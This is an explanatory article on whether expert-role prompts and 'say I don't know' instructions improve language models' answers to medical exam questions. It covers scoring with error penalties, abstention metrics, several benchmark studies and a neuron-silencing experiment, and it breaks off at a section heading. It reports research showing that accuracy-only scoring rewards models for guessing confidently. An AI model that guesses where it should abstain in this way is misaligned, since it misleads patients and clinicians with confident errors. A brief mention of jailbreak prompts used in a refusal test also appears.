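# Telling AI models to act as medical experts and to say "I don't know": effects on the quality of clinical answers

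## The two kinds of prompt and how their effects are measured

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Patients, students and clinicians put medical questions both to general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and to models trained specially for medicine, such as MedGemma. The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It contains the question and often a system prompt, which gives instructions before the question and usually comes from whoever deploys the model. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), warns that minor changes in wording or tone can markedly change how relevant and accurate the output is.

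Two instructions are common in prompts for medical questions. A role prompt tells the model who to be, as in "You are an emergency physician". Some papers call this role a persona, and AI vendors recommend the technique in their published guides. The other instruction tells the model to admit when it does not know the answer. Whether either instruction improves the answers depends partly on how the experimenter scores an "I don't know", and common scoring methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers.

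### One question under four prompts

One example is an exam question from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), shortened here. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex with a new partner. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture is negative. Which is the most likely cause: (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* or (D) *Treponema pallidum*? The right answer is A, a sexually transmitted bacterium that often leaves white cells in the urine and few other signs.

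An experimenter can put this question to a model under four system prompts.

| Condition | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction (the baseline prompt) | Answer the following question. |
| Role only | You are an emergency physician. Answer the following question. |
| Ignorance only | Answer the following question. If you do not know the answer, say "I don't know". |
| Both | You are an emergency physician. Answer the following question. If you do not know the answer, say "I don't know". |

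The question stays the same, so over many questions a difference between two rows measures the effect of the added sentence, apart from chance variation between runs of the same model. The last row needs its own test because the combined effect of the two sentences may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if a role makes the answers more assertive, it could partly cancel the effect of the instruction to say "I don't know". Comparing only "both" with "neither" doesn't show which sentence caused a difference.

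The argument for the role prompt is that models train on text that includes both specialists' case reports and laypeople's forum posts, and they continue the text they are given. A prompt that opens by naming a physician should therefore make the answer more like physicians' writing, which more often links white cells and a negative culture to chlamydia. But the role adds no medical facts to the prompt, so it can help only where the model already has the knowledge from training and the baseline prompt fails to draw it out.

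The baseline prompt in the example offers four letters and no way to decline, so a model with no good grounds for any of them will still pick one. The ignorance instruction is meant to replace such guesses with "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists similar hints that experimenters have tried, such as "Answer the question only if answerable". In a multiple-choice test, experimenters can also add an abstention option, a fifth choice that reads "I don't know", although models seldom pick it.

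An instruction to say "I don't know" works only if the model can distinguish the answers it is likely to get right from those it isn't, and the instruction makes it use that distinction when deciding whether to answer. This does not always happen. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

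A model can abstain by saying "I don't know" or, in medicine, by asking for more information, since it declines to commit to an answer in both cases. Wen and colleagues also describe partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer but then guesses anyway. Free-text studies need a rule for classifying such responses. Multiple-choice studies avoid this problem, but a wrong letter doesn't show whether the model was uncertain. This matters when counting confident errors, which are wrong answers given with no sign of doubt.

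### The question sets

Three collections of multiple-choice questions recur in the experiments. Jin and colleagues compiled MedQA, which has 12,723 English questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, including 1,273 in the test set. Each question typically has a paragraph about a patient and four options. For *MedMCQA* (2022), Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu gathered 193,155 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and mock tests. These questions average only about 13 words. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected JAMA Clinical Challenge, a set of 1,524 difficult real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association. Each case has a long description and four options, but the set leaves out the images.

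The benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for a prompt to help. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the best MedQA score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7%, while the best MedMCQA score still trails human experts. Across the 61 models that Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested for *Medmarks*, the mean was 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. On JAMA Clinical Challenge, Chen and colleagues measured about 67% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old. A role prompt can hardly raise a MedQA score of 94.7%, whatever it does elsewhere, and an instruction to say "I don't know" can prevent few errors when the model makes few.

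### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

The usual score on all three sets is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention earns nothing, just like a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech compare this to a school exam with no penalty for errors, where an unsure student should always guess.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the model's best candidate answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's plain-language summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. Guessing gains much more on a medical exam. A random choice among four options is right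 a quarter of the time, and always choosing the same letter can do better if the right answers are unevenly spread across the letters. A model that always answered A would score 33.7% on the 2,816 single-choice questions in MedMCQA's validation set, according to *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026).

Developers also use scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version of a model to release. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. They conclude that models always behave as if they are taking a test, and that occasional tests of honesty cannot outweigh the many that reward a guess. None of the ten benchmarks is medical, but MedQA, MedMCQA and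 JAMA Clinical Challenge also give no credit for "I don't know". This scoring gives developers a reason to favour models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much of any model's guessing it causes.

A later paper by the same group, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how far accuracy can mislead. The researchers gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a general-knowledge test. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model was therefore more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, saying that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost entirely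 stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first run had therefore come from abstaining.

### Charging for errors

A score that subtracts points for wrong answers removes the automatic advantage of guessing. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose λ points, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the experimenter chooses. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect, if it answers,

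*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of λ = 3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A penalty of 1 lowers this threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is plain accuracy. A blind guess among four options earns an average of a quarter of a point under plain accuracy, but loses an average of 2 points when λ = 3.

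The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for a classifier that may reject a case at a cost, and some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the prompt itself should state the threshold and the penalty, in words such as "Answer only if you are > t confident". (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

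Telling models the penalty for wrong answers changes how they respond. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models of the time and scored them with a penalty of 1, first without telling them and then with the rule in the prompt. They worded the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. The average score per question rose for all four models: from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold went up, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question.

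The shortfall is in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will pass a 75% threshold on many questions where it should have abstained, even if it follows the instruction faithfully, so rewording the prompt may not fix the problem.

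No formula gives the right λ. Setting it to 3 assumes that one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, but in medicine the balance depends on the question. A missed heart attack does far more harm than the wrong name for a harmless rash, yet a single λ penalizes both equally. Scoring abstentions as zero is also an assumption, and it suits readers who can easily ask a doctor instead better than those who can't. The 2025 paper acknowledges that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. Its 2026 successor adds that real users rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions.

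### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions under the baseline prompt and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A new prompt with an ignorance instruction makes it abstain on 20 of the questions, 10 that it had got right and 10 that it had got wrong. Its other 80 answers do not change, which leaves 70 right and 10 wrong.

Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls from 100% to 80%. Selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right, rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). Errors halve, from 20 to 10. But plain accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, so a study that reported only that measure would make the prompt look harmful. With λ = 3, the score rises from 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 to 70 − 3 × 10 = 40.

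The table also includes, as a control, a model that abstains on 20 randomly chosen questions. On average, 4 of those 20 answers would have been wrong, which matches the baseline error rate.

| | Baseline prompt | New prompt | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 80 / 20 / 0 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 64 / 16 / 20 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 70% | 64% |
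| Selective accuracy | 80% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Precision of abstention | – | 50% | 20% |
| Recall of abstention | – | 50% | 20% |

Random abstention also reduces errors, from 20 to 16, because the model answers fewer questions, but selective accuracy stays at 80%. A fall in errors is therefore weak evidence that an instruction has made a model better at recognising what it does not know.

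The last two rows measure that ability directly. Precision of abstention is the share of abstentions that prevented an error. For the new prompt, this is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Recall is the share of potential errors that abstention prevented. The baseline run had 20 errors and the new prompt prevented 10 of them, so recall is also 50%. The two figures match only because there were as many abstentions as baseline errors. If the model had abstained on 40 questions and prevented the same 10 errors, recall would still be 50% but precision would drop to 25%.

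Wen and colleagues define both measures using labels that mark each question as one to answer or one to decline. In a test of prompts, the baseline run can supply these labels if the experimenter keeps the results for each question, not just the totals. The labels are imperfect because the model might get different questions wrong in a second baseline run, and because a new prompt can also change the model's answers when it doesn't abstain. A role prompt in particular may make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, with little change in the total.

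At λ = 1 the new prompt leaves the score unchanged at 60 points, because the model had been right on exactly half of the questions it dropped. Each abstention that prevents an error saves λ points, and each one that discards a right answer loses 1 point. Abstaining therefore raises the score only if its precision, the share of abstentions that prevent an error, is above 1/(1 + λ). That threshold is one half at λ = 1 and one quarter at λ = 3.

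This minimum is harder for a stronger model to reach. A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA gets only about 5 questions in 100 wrong, so random abstention has a precision of about 5%, and the model's abstentions must be roughly five times as precise as that to break even at λ = 3. GPT-4 got about 33% of the JAMA Clinical Challenge cases wrong, so at λ = 3 even random abstention would have raised its score. A higher penalised score on a hard question set can therefore come from indiscriminate caution, which can only be detected by checking selective accuracy or precision.

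Published studies do not all report the same measures. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sorts the common ones by how they score an abstention. Plain accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, and a count of errors over all questions counts it as a right one. Selective accuracy leaves abstentions out, so it does not show how many questions went unanswered. The paper's solution is to compare methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. This is easy with a method that attaches a numerical confidence to each answer, because the experimenter can move the cut-off and measure the error rate at different levels of coverage. A single fixed prompt gives an error rate at only one level. To compare the prompt in the example with a confidence-based method, the experimenter would set the cut-off so that the method also answers 80 questions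 in 100, and then check whether it makes more or fewer than 10 errors.

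## Whether an expert role makes medical answers more accurate

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists examples of AI vendors advising users to assign a role. Google tells users to "assign a role" in its Vertex AI guide, Anthropic's documentation has a template with the words "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer" in its developer materials.

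Most controlled comparisons, in medicine and in other subjects, have not found that telling a model to act as an expert makes its answers more accurate. The main exception is a dental study in which nine of ten models scored higher when the prompt called them dentists, but the test had only 28 questions.

### Tests on medical questions

*Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5…* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of three recent medical tests. It used 300 multiple-choice ophthalmology questions from StatPearls, a question bank that doctors use in training, and none of them needed an image. The baseline prompt asked the model to select the single best answer and give its reasoning. The role prompt called the model "an ophthalmology expert with advanced knowledge", asked it to read the question carefully, choose one answer and explain its choice, and added that it "may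 not remain silent". Each of five models answered every question three times under each prompt, always in a new chat, for a total of 900 answers per model per prompt.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Role prompt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 0.96 |
| o3 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 82.8% | 0.66 |

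The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two prompts worked equally well. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of these is close. Four of the five models did slightly worse with the role, and the average fell by half a point. With 900 answers on each side, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 4 points, so a large gain is unlikely for these models, but the study could have missed a small one.

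The role prompt also ordered the model to answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of that order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that once a prompt demands a definite answer, performance on such questions depends mainly on what the model knows and how well it reasons.

The dental study is about infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection that can follow dental work when bacteria enter the blood. Patients at high risk take antibiotics beforehand. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) used the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline to write 28 true/false questions about who needs the antibiotics, which ones to give and when. Between 20 March and 2 April 2025, they put each question to ten models five times with the one-sentence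 role prompt "You are an experienced dentist." and five times without it. In both conditions, software searched the guideline for the passages closest to the question and added them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation).

Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) misreport this result in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review of 35 studies. They write that the role raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven models. Both percentages are in the dental paper, but they belong to different models. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 83.6% without the role, the best result in that condition, and Grok 3 beta scored 90.0% with it. The number seven may come from the seven newest of the ten models, or from the same group's earlier study, *Accuracy of large language models for infective endocarditis prophylaxis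 in dental procedures* (2024), which put the same questions to seven models without retrieval. The results for each model were as follows.

| Model | No role | "You are an experienced dentist" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 beta | 74.3% | 90.0% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.3% | 79.3% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.0% | 88.6% | +8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.0% | +7.1 |
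| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 75.7% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.1% | 67.9% | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 84.3% | +5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 47.1% | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 83.6% | 85.0% | +1.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.4% | 79.3% | −2.1 |

The average over the ten models rose from 70.3% to 76.7%. According to the paper's text, every model improved, but its table shows a fall for o3-mini. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues report that the gains were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence against an effect, because the test may have been unable to detect one. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs of results. If they matched each model's five runs without the role to its five runs with it, the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.0625, even if all five runs improved.

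A gain in accuracy also doesn't show which errors the role prevented. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out in *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, a letter about the dental study, that withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve does much more harm than giving them to a patient at low risk. The study counts both errors equally.

*How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) did separate the two directions of error. Vital pulp therapy aims to preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth and can spare the patient a root canal. The researchers turned a guideline into 26 yes/no questions and tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist." Two people each asked every question three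 times a day for three days, from 31 October to 2 November 2025, which gave 18 answers per question for each model and prompt. The main analysis used the nine that one person collected.

Average accuracy was between 91% and 97%, and the role had no significant effect on it. The direction of the errors appeared to shift, but none of the changes was significant. With the role, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "no" to 10.2% of the questions whose right answer was "yes", up from 3.7%. Such an error could lead a dentist to perform an unnecessary root canal. Gemini's increase amounts to seven extra wrong answers, which could all have come from a single question, asked nine times. DeepSeek-V3's wrong "yes" answers fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, and its wrong "no" answers fell to zero.

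### Tests on other subjects

These medical results extend a broader finding by Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023). In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, they tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. The questions came from 26 subjects, including clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine. They used open models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and four phrasings, including "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". No role significantly improved accuracy compared with asking the question alone. Most roles made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy.

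They also tested whether a role helps when it fits the subject, such as a doctor for a medical question. Roles that matched the subject did better than roles that did not, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. With so many questions, even this small difference was statistically significant. Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a role works by making the model write as an expert.

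Basil and colleagues at Wharton used harder questions and many more repeats. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. None of the categories was clinical medicine. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The expert roles followed the pattern "You are a world-class expert in physics", with a phrase about deep knowledge of the field.

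On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. All five expert roles improved the accuracy of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a gain of 8.9 points for the engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Its only significant improvement on GPQA Diamond, 9.8 points, came from a prompt that called it a young child who sometimes mixes things up. A few odd results like this are likely in dozens of comparisons.

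Basil and colleagues may have missed a small benefit of expert roles because their baseline already contained a mild role. They used GPQA's default system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so they measured only what an expert role added to that. This probably matters little, because Zheng and colleagues used the question alone as their baseline and reached the same conclusion.

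When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in an unrelated field, the model declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question (42%), usually replying that it lacked the relevant expertise. But calling the model an economics expert, for example, did not change its knowledge of physics. Because these abstentions depended on the assigned role, they are a poor guide to which answers would have been wrong.

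This matters when a hospital or company gives a model a fixed specialist role, because a patient may ask a model acting as an ophthalmologist about chest pain. The Wharton test did not include a medical mismatch like this, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash stood out for refusing. Still, a developer who adds "say 'I don't know'" to a specialist role should check whether the model abstains because the question is hard or because it falls outside the specialty.

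Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report the clearest harm to accuracy. They tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, a short role such as "You are a mathematician" lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%. A role of about 150 tokens, or word pieces, lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. The larger loss with the longer role fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

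Some of the loss may come from how the researchers scored the answers. They calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of the letters A to D and took the most likely one, instead of letting the model write a reply. With role prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The role for those questions was only a helpful assistant, which is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of social science. More likely, the added text disturbed the choice of letter, and a written reply might have shown a smaller loss. Other models lost much less. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 59.8% to 58.4%.

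The study also didn't test a doctor role. MMLU puts its medical subjects in a category called "Other", and Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant role for that category too. Qwen2.5-7B's score there fell from 76.4% to 70.7%, but this does not show how the prompt "You are a physician" would have affected it.

Roles did help with tasks that depend on style or caution. When another language model graded written answers from 1 to 10, long expert roles raised the scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions. According to Hu and colleagues, the science role produced a structured format that the grading model scored higher, but it added no facts. On 79 prompts designed to bypass safety training, a "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. A role can therefore make an answer look better or more careful without making it more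 accurate.

Hu and colleagues then trained an add-on, PRISM, that applies what the model learned from role-prompted answers only to the kinds of question where a role had helped. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on MMLU, and its written answers scored slightly higher.

*Principled Personas* (2025) found a more favourable result, with expert roles often helping or making no difference and only occasionally doing harm. Irrelevant details in the role, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. A role prompt that gives an invented doctor a name and a life story could therefore do worse than a plain job title.

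### Why the dental result differs

The dental models gained 6.4 points on average, while the ophthalmology models lost half a point. Useful task information in the prompts does not appear to explain the difference. A prompt such as "You are a dentist who follows the 2021 guideline" would tell the model which rules to apply, but the dental prompt named only a profession and an amount of experience, and the guideline passages were present with or without it. The longer ophthalmology prompt contained extra instructions and produced no gain.

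Room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference either. In the dental table, the two models with the highest baselines, DeepSeek Reasoner and o3-mini, did have the two weakest results, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest baseline, 42.1%, and gained less than most. The ophthalmology models had baselines of 69% to 84%, which left plenty of room, and they still didn't improve. The Wharton researchers chose their MMLU-Pro subjects partly because models scored lower on them, and most models gained nothing there either. In the endodontic study, by contrast, accuracy was above 90%, which left little room for a role to improve it.

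Differences between the models do not fully explain the conflicting results either, because some models appear in more than one study. GPT-4o gained 5.7 points when told to act as a dentist, became slightly less accurate as an endodontist and showed no significant gain in the Wharton tests. The three studies may not have used identical versions of GPT-4o, but these results suggest that the questions or the scoring mattered more than the model. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that roles matter less today than when language models first came out. That may be true, but Zheng and colleagues found no benefit in models from 2022 to 2024, and the models in the dental studies date from the same period as those in the Wharton tests. The newest model in any of these comparisons is Gemini 3 Flash,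 from December 2025, so none of them covers the strongest models of late 2026.

Chance is a more plausible explanation. A model's answers vary between runs, so asking each question only once can make luck look like an effect. In the ophthalmology study, GPT-5 was much less consistent across its three runs than the other models. All three medical studies and the Wharton researchers repeated their questions, but the dental study had only 28 different ones. With the role, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer in all five runs to 27 of them, so repeating them added almost no information. Each question is worth 3.6 points, so the average gain of 6.4 points equals fewer than two questions.

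A small test is especially likely to mislead if a role helps on some questions and hurts on others. Basil and colleagues found that scores on individual questions rose or fell sharply, even where the average hardly moved. Suppose a role changes a model's answer on 6 of 28 questions, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or create one. In about 11% of such tests, at least five of the six changes will be improvements, raising the score by at least 14 percentage points even though the role has no effect on average. In a test of 300 questions with the same share of changed answers, chance would produce a rise that large less than once in a million tests.

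This could explain the gain of any one dental model, but it is less convincing when nine out of ten improved. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine would rise only about 1% of the time. But that figure assumes the ten results are independent, and the models all answered the same 28 questions with the help of the same guideline. If the role happened to suit a few of those questions, many models would have improved together.

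Another possible explanation is that Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked a reply as wrong if it expressed uncertainty or refused to answer, but accepted "generally true" and "partially true" as "true". A model could therefore score higher with the role just by giving definite answers more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's baseline of 42.1% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which may mean that many of its replies were non-committal, although consistent errors would have the same effect. Both prompts in the ophthalmology study asked for one answer, so a role could do little to raise scores in this way.

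The dental paper does not report how many replies were uncertain, so this explanation remains untested. If it is right, the extra points came from fewer abstentions, and confident errors may also have increased. A new test could check this by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but it would need a few hundred questions. For now, the dental study is a reason to test a dentist role further, but it does not show that the role improves a model's use of dental knowledge.

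Even if roles have no effect on average, the choice of role seems to matter. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 roles and, as a control, 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the roles than across the rewordings, so changes in wording alone don't explain the differences. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose markedly when they picked the best of their 162 roles for each question. But they used the answer key to pick it, and 162 attempts at a question will often include a right answer by luck. When they tried to choose the role without the key, for example by training a classifier to predict it, most methods did little better than a random choice, and for the Qwen model they did worse.

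## What a clinical role changes inside the model

Exam scores alone don't show how a role affects the model's processing, because a role that fixes as many answers as it breaks can earn the same score as one that changes only the wording. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to test whether roles from medical student to senior specialist change the reasoning or only the style of writing. They concluded that only the style changes. Clinical roles did have little effect on the models' exam scores, but the internal tests could easily have missed a change in reasoning, and the researchers did not measure style.

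### Roles, models and questions

Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write prompts for ten clinical roles. Each prompt contained some background or guidance on behaviour, the name of the role and an instruction to answer the question. The paper doesn't list all ten roles, but it reports accuracy for seven, from medical student to surgeon. A separate analysis of seniority runs from medical student through attending physician and chief physician to "senior medical expert".

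The baseline prompt was "Please provide the most appropriate answer to the following medical question." As a control, the researchers tried irrelevant text such as "This is a sentence." If a role helped no more than the irrelevant text, its medical content would have added nothing.

The researchers tested six general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The tests of the models' internal workings covered only the three smallest Qwen models. The questions came from the MedQA test set, MedMCQA (4,183 questions) and the medical and biological subjects of MMLU (1,083). The researchers turned off random sampling so chance variation between runs would not affect the comparison.

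On MedQA, the three strongest models scored as follows.

| Role | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 72.3% | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Resident | 70.5% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Expert doctor | 70.7% | 78.2% | 89.8% |
| American doctor | 71.4% | 81.1% | 89.6% |
| Chinese doctor | 70.5% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Emergency doctor | 70.5% | 78.2% | 88.9% |
| Surgeon | 70.1% | 79.4% | 88.8% |

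The best and worst roles were never more than 2.9 points apart, and scores did not rise with seniority. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o both scored higher when told to act as a medical student than as an expert doctor. Compared with the baseline or the irrelevant sentence, the roles changed accuracy across the six models by less than 2 points on MedQA and MedMCQA, and by almost nothing on the MMLU questions. Most differences were not statistically significant, in line with the other studies of exam questions.

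Liang and colleagues compared pairs of roles using McNemar's test, which counts the questions that the model answered correctly with only one of the two prompts. The test finds no difference when gains and losses cancel out, so these results cannot show whether the model reached its answers in the same way with both roles.

### How the silencing test works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Liang and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron. They wanted to know whether a role has its own circuit, a set of neurons that the model depends on for that role but not for others.

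They gave the model the same question with and without the role and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the prompt. Let *r*(*l*, *i*) be this average for neuron *i* in layer *l* with the role prompt, and *b*(*l*, *i*) the average with the baseline prompt. The neuron's sensitivity to the role is the absolute difference:

Δ(*l*, *i*) = | *r*(*l*, *i*) − *b*(*l*, *i*) |.

A layer's score *s*(*l*) is the mean of these differences over its *d* neurons:

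*s*(*l*) = [Δ(*l*, 1) + Δ(*l*, 2) + … + Δ(*l*, *d*)] / *d*.

The researchers took the four layers with the highest scores and, in each one, the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. Call this set *N*. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 neurons per layer in this sense, *N* contains about 720. They then ran the exam again with these neurons silenced. If *h*(*l*, *t*, *i*) is the activation of neuron *i* in layer *l* at token *t*, the silenced model uses

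*h*′(*l*, *t*, *i*) = 0 if neuron *i* of layer *l* is in *N*, and *h*(*l*, *t*, *i*) otherwise.

As a control, they silenced the same share of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

Comparing roles is the decisive test of whether a role has its own circuit. Let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the fall in accuracy when the model plays role *A* and the experimenter silences the neurons selected for role *B*. If the medical student role has its own circuit, a model playing a student should lose more accuracy when the student neurons are silenced than when the resident neurons are, so *D*(student, student) should be clearly larger than *D*(student, resident). If the two values are about equal, the silenced neurons matter to both roles or to neither.

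### What silencing did to accuracy

With Qwen2.5-32B on MedQA, silencing a role's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the medical student, 5.1 for the resident and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. The largest difference between roles, 1.4 points (about 18 questions), was not significant. Swapping neurons between the student and the resident had no significant effect either (p = 0.317 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.362 for the 32-billion-parameter model). Liang and colleagues infer that the model relies on the same processing whichever doctor it plays.

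Another table in the paper is hard to reconcile with these figures, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The table shows how far accuracy falls as the researchers silence more neurons, but it does not name the model. When they silence 5% of neurons in four layers, as in the main experiment, accuracy on MedQA falls by 46.0 points, roughly eight to ten times the falls above. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the MMLU questions falls by 75.7 points. Even a model that had answered everything correctly would score 24.3% after that fall, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Such heavy damage would hide any difference between roles, because a model that can no longer produce usable answers fails in all of them.

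### Whether the test could have found a role's circuit

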